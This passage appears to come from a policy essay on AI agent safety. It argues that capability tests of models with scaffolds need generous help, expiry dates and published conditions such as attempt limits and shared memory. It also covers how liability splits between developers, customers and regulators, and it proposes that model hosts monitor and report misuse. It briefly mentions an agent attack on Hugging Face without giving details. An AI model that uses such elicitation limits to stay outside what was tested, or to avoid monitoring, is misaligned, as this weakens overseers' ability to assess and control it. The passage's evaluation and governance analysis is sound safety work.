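The Code asks developers to account only for risks they can reasonably foresee. That seems right as a standard of fault, but it doesn't make an unforeseen scaffold less dangerous. A developer can reduce the problem by giving the model more help in tests than any likely scaffold would. It could supply a correct plan and most of the finished work, as Ríos-García and colleagues did when they gave agents steps from a successful run. If the model still fails an essential step, better planning or memory probably won't be enough for it to succeed.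 If it succeeds, the developer knows which kind of help to watch for.

The result should then come with an expiry date, so that people don't rely on it after its assumptions have stopped being true. METR limited its forecast to six months and warned that a breakthrough could upset the trend sooner. New scaffolds appear at least as quickly as new models, and a change of scaffold alone nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench.

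### Who is responsible for the loop?

If safety depends on the system, a developer can blame the customer who added the loop, and the customer can reply that the developer had called the model safe. Narayanan and Kapoor think the belief that a model can be safe on its own has lasted partly because it avoids this argument. If safety were a property of the model, companies would be liable only when its guarantees failed. They admit that without this belief, responsibility for misuse becomes "extremely messy".

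Stating the conditions of a safety claim would settle who was responsible in some cases. Suppose a developer tested a model for 50 attempts without saved progress and claimed it was safe under those conditions. If harm occurs within those limits, the developer's claim was wrong. If a customer knowingly ran 10,000 attempts with a shared memory, the customer left the tested conditions and should have made a new assessment. This works only if the developer publishes the limits in terms that a customer can check, so "tested with strong elicitation" would not be enough.

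Regulators face a similar division. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a maritime authority that would be responsible for an AI that plans ships' voyages, but has neither the powers nor the capacity to oversee the general model underneath it. A regulator of models may know little about ships. The Code warns that information about what led up to a serious incident is also often scattered, and that some of it may be gone by the time a developer learns of the incident. It therefore asks developers to set up ways to collect this information beforehand.

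In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had trained the models, run the scaffold and set the tasks, so it could not blame a customer. Criminal operators are harder to deal with because published limits will not persuade them to stop. For these cases, Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a legal principle that puts the duty to prevent harm on whoever can do so at the lowest cost. They would require anyone who hosts a model, including a downloadable one, to monitor for misuse and report it. Even a host that neither trained the model nor wrote the loop may be the only party able to see a thousand failed attempts from one account.
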